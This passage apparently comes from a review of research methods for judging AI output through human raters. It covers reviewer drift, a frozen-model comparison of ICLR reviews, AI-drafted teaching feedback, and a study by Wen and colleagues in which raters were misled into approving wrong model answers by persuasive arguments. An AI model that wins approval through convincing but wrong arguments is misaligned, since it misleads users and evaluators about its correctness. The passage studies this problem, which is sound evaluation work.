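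The new reviewer was much stricter about delays in the agent's responses but hardly stricter about the structure of the conversation, so one overall correction would have been wrong for both. A developer who uses the four-group design should likewise do the calculation separately for each aspect of quality.

Support tickets, an outside measure, also pointed to improvement. Tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, although ticket counts also depend on how readily people complain. Zhang and Esposito acknowledge that a drift common to both main reviewers would look exactly like a change in the agent. Mixing some of the March recordings into later batches would have tested for this drift.

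*Do Reviewers Still Reward Lexical Complexity?* (2026) uses a frozen language model instead of a reference set. It compares human reviewers at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, with the model, which scores the same papers. If the humans' preferences shift over the years and the model's do not, the humans have probably changed rather than the papers. This inference can tolerate errors by the model if they are the same every year. That condition is doubtful for AI outputs, because Li found that fixed judges made different errors on successive versions of coding agents.

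*AI Assistance for Discretionary Work* (2026) combines randomized suggestions with outside raters. For a semester, teaching assistants either received AI drafts of feedback on students' assignments or did not. Three course experts who were not involved in the experiment then compared feedback from the two conditions, shown in random order. They compared only submissions that had received some feedback. Since the drafts could affect whether an assistant gave feedback at all, this selection may have undone part of the randomization.

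Wen and colleagues combined new raters, two versions of a model and known outcomes. For part of their sample, they chose tasks on which both versions were right or both were wrong. This held correctness constant, so any difference in approval most likely came from rater error that differed between the versions. They also dismissed recruits who blindly agreed with the model's arguments during training. The remaining raters were therefore more careful than typical newcomers, so the study may understate how often ordinary users would be misled.

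Chen and colleagues have proposed the experiment that would be most informative about E, but it has not yet been run. People would work with either a stronger or a weaker AI on matched tasks, then rate the same saved pairs of answers immediately and after a delay. Because everyone would rate identical answers, any gap between the groups would come from the AI they had used, and the delayed ratings would show how long it lasts. Including answers with known flaws could help show whether experience makes people stricter or better at finding faults.
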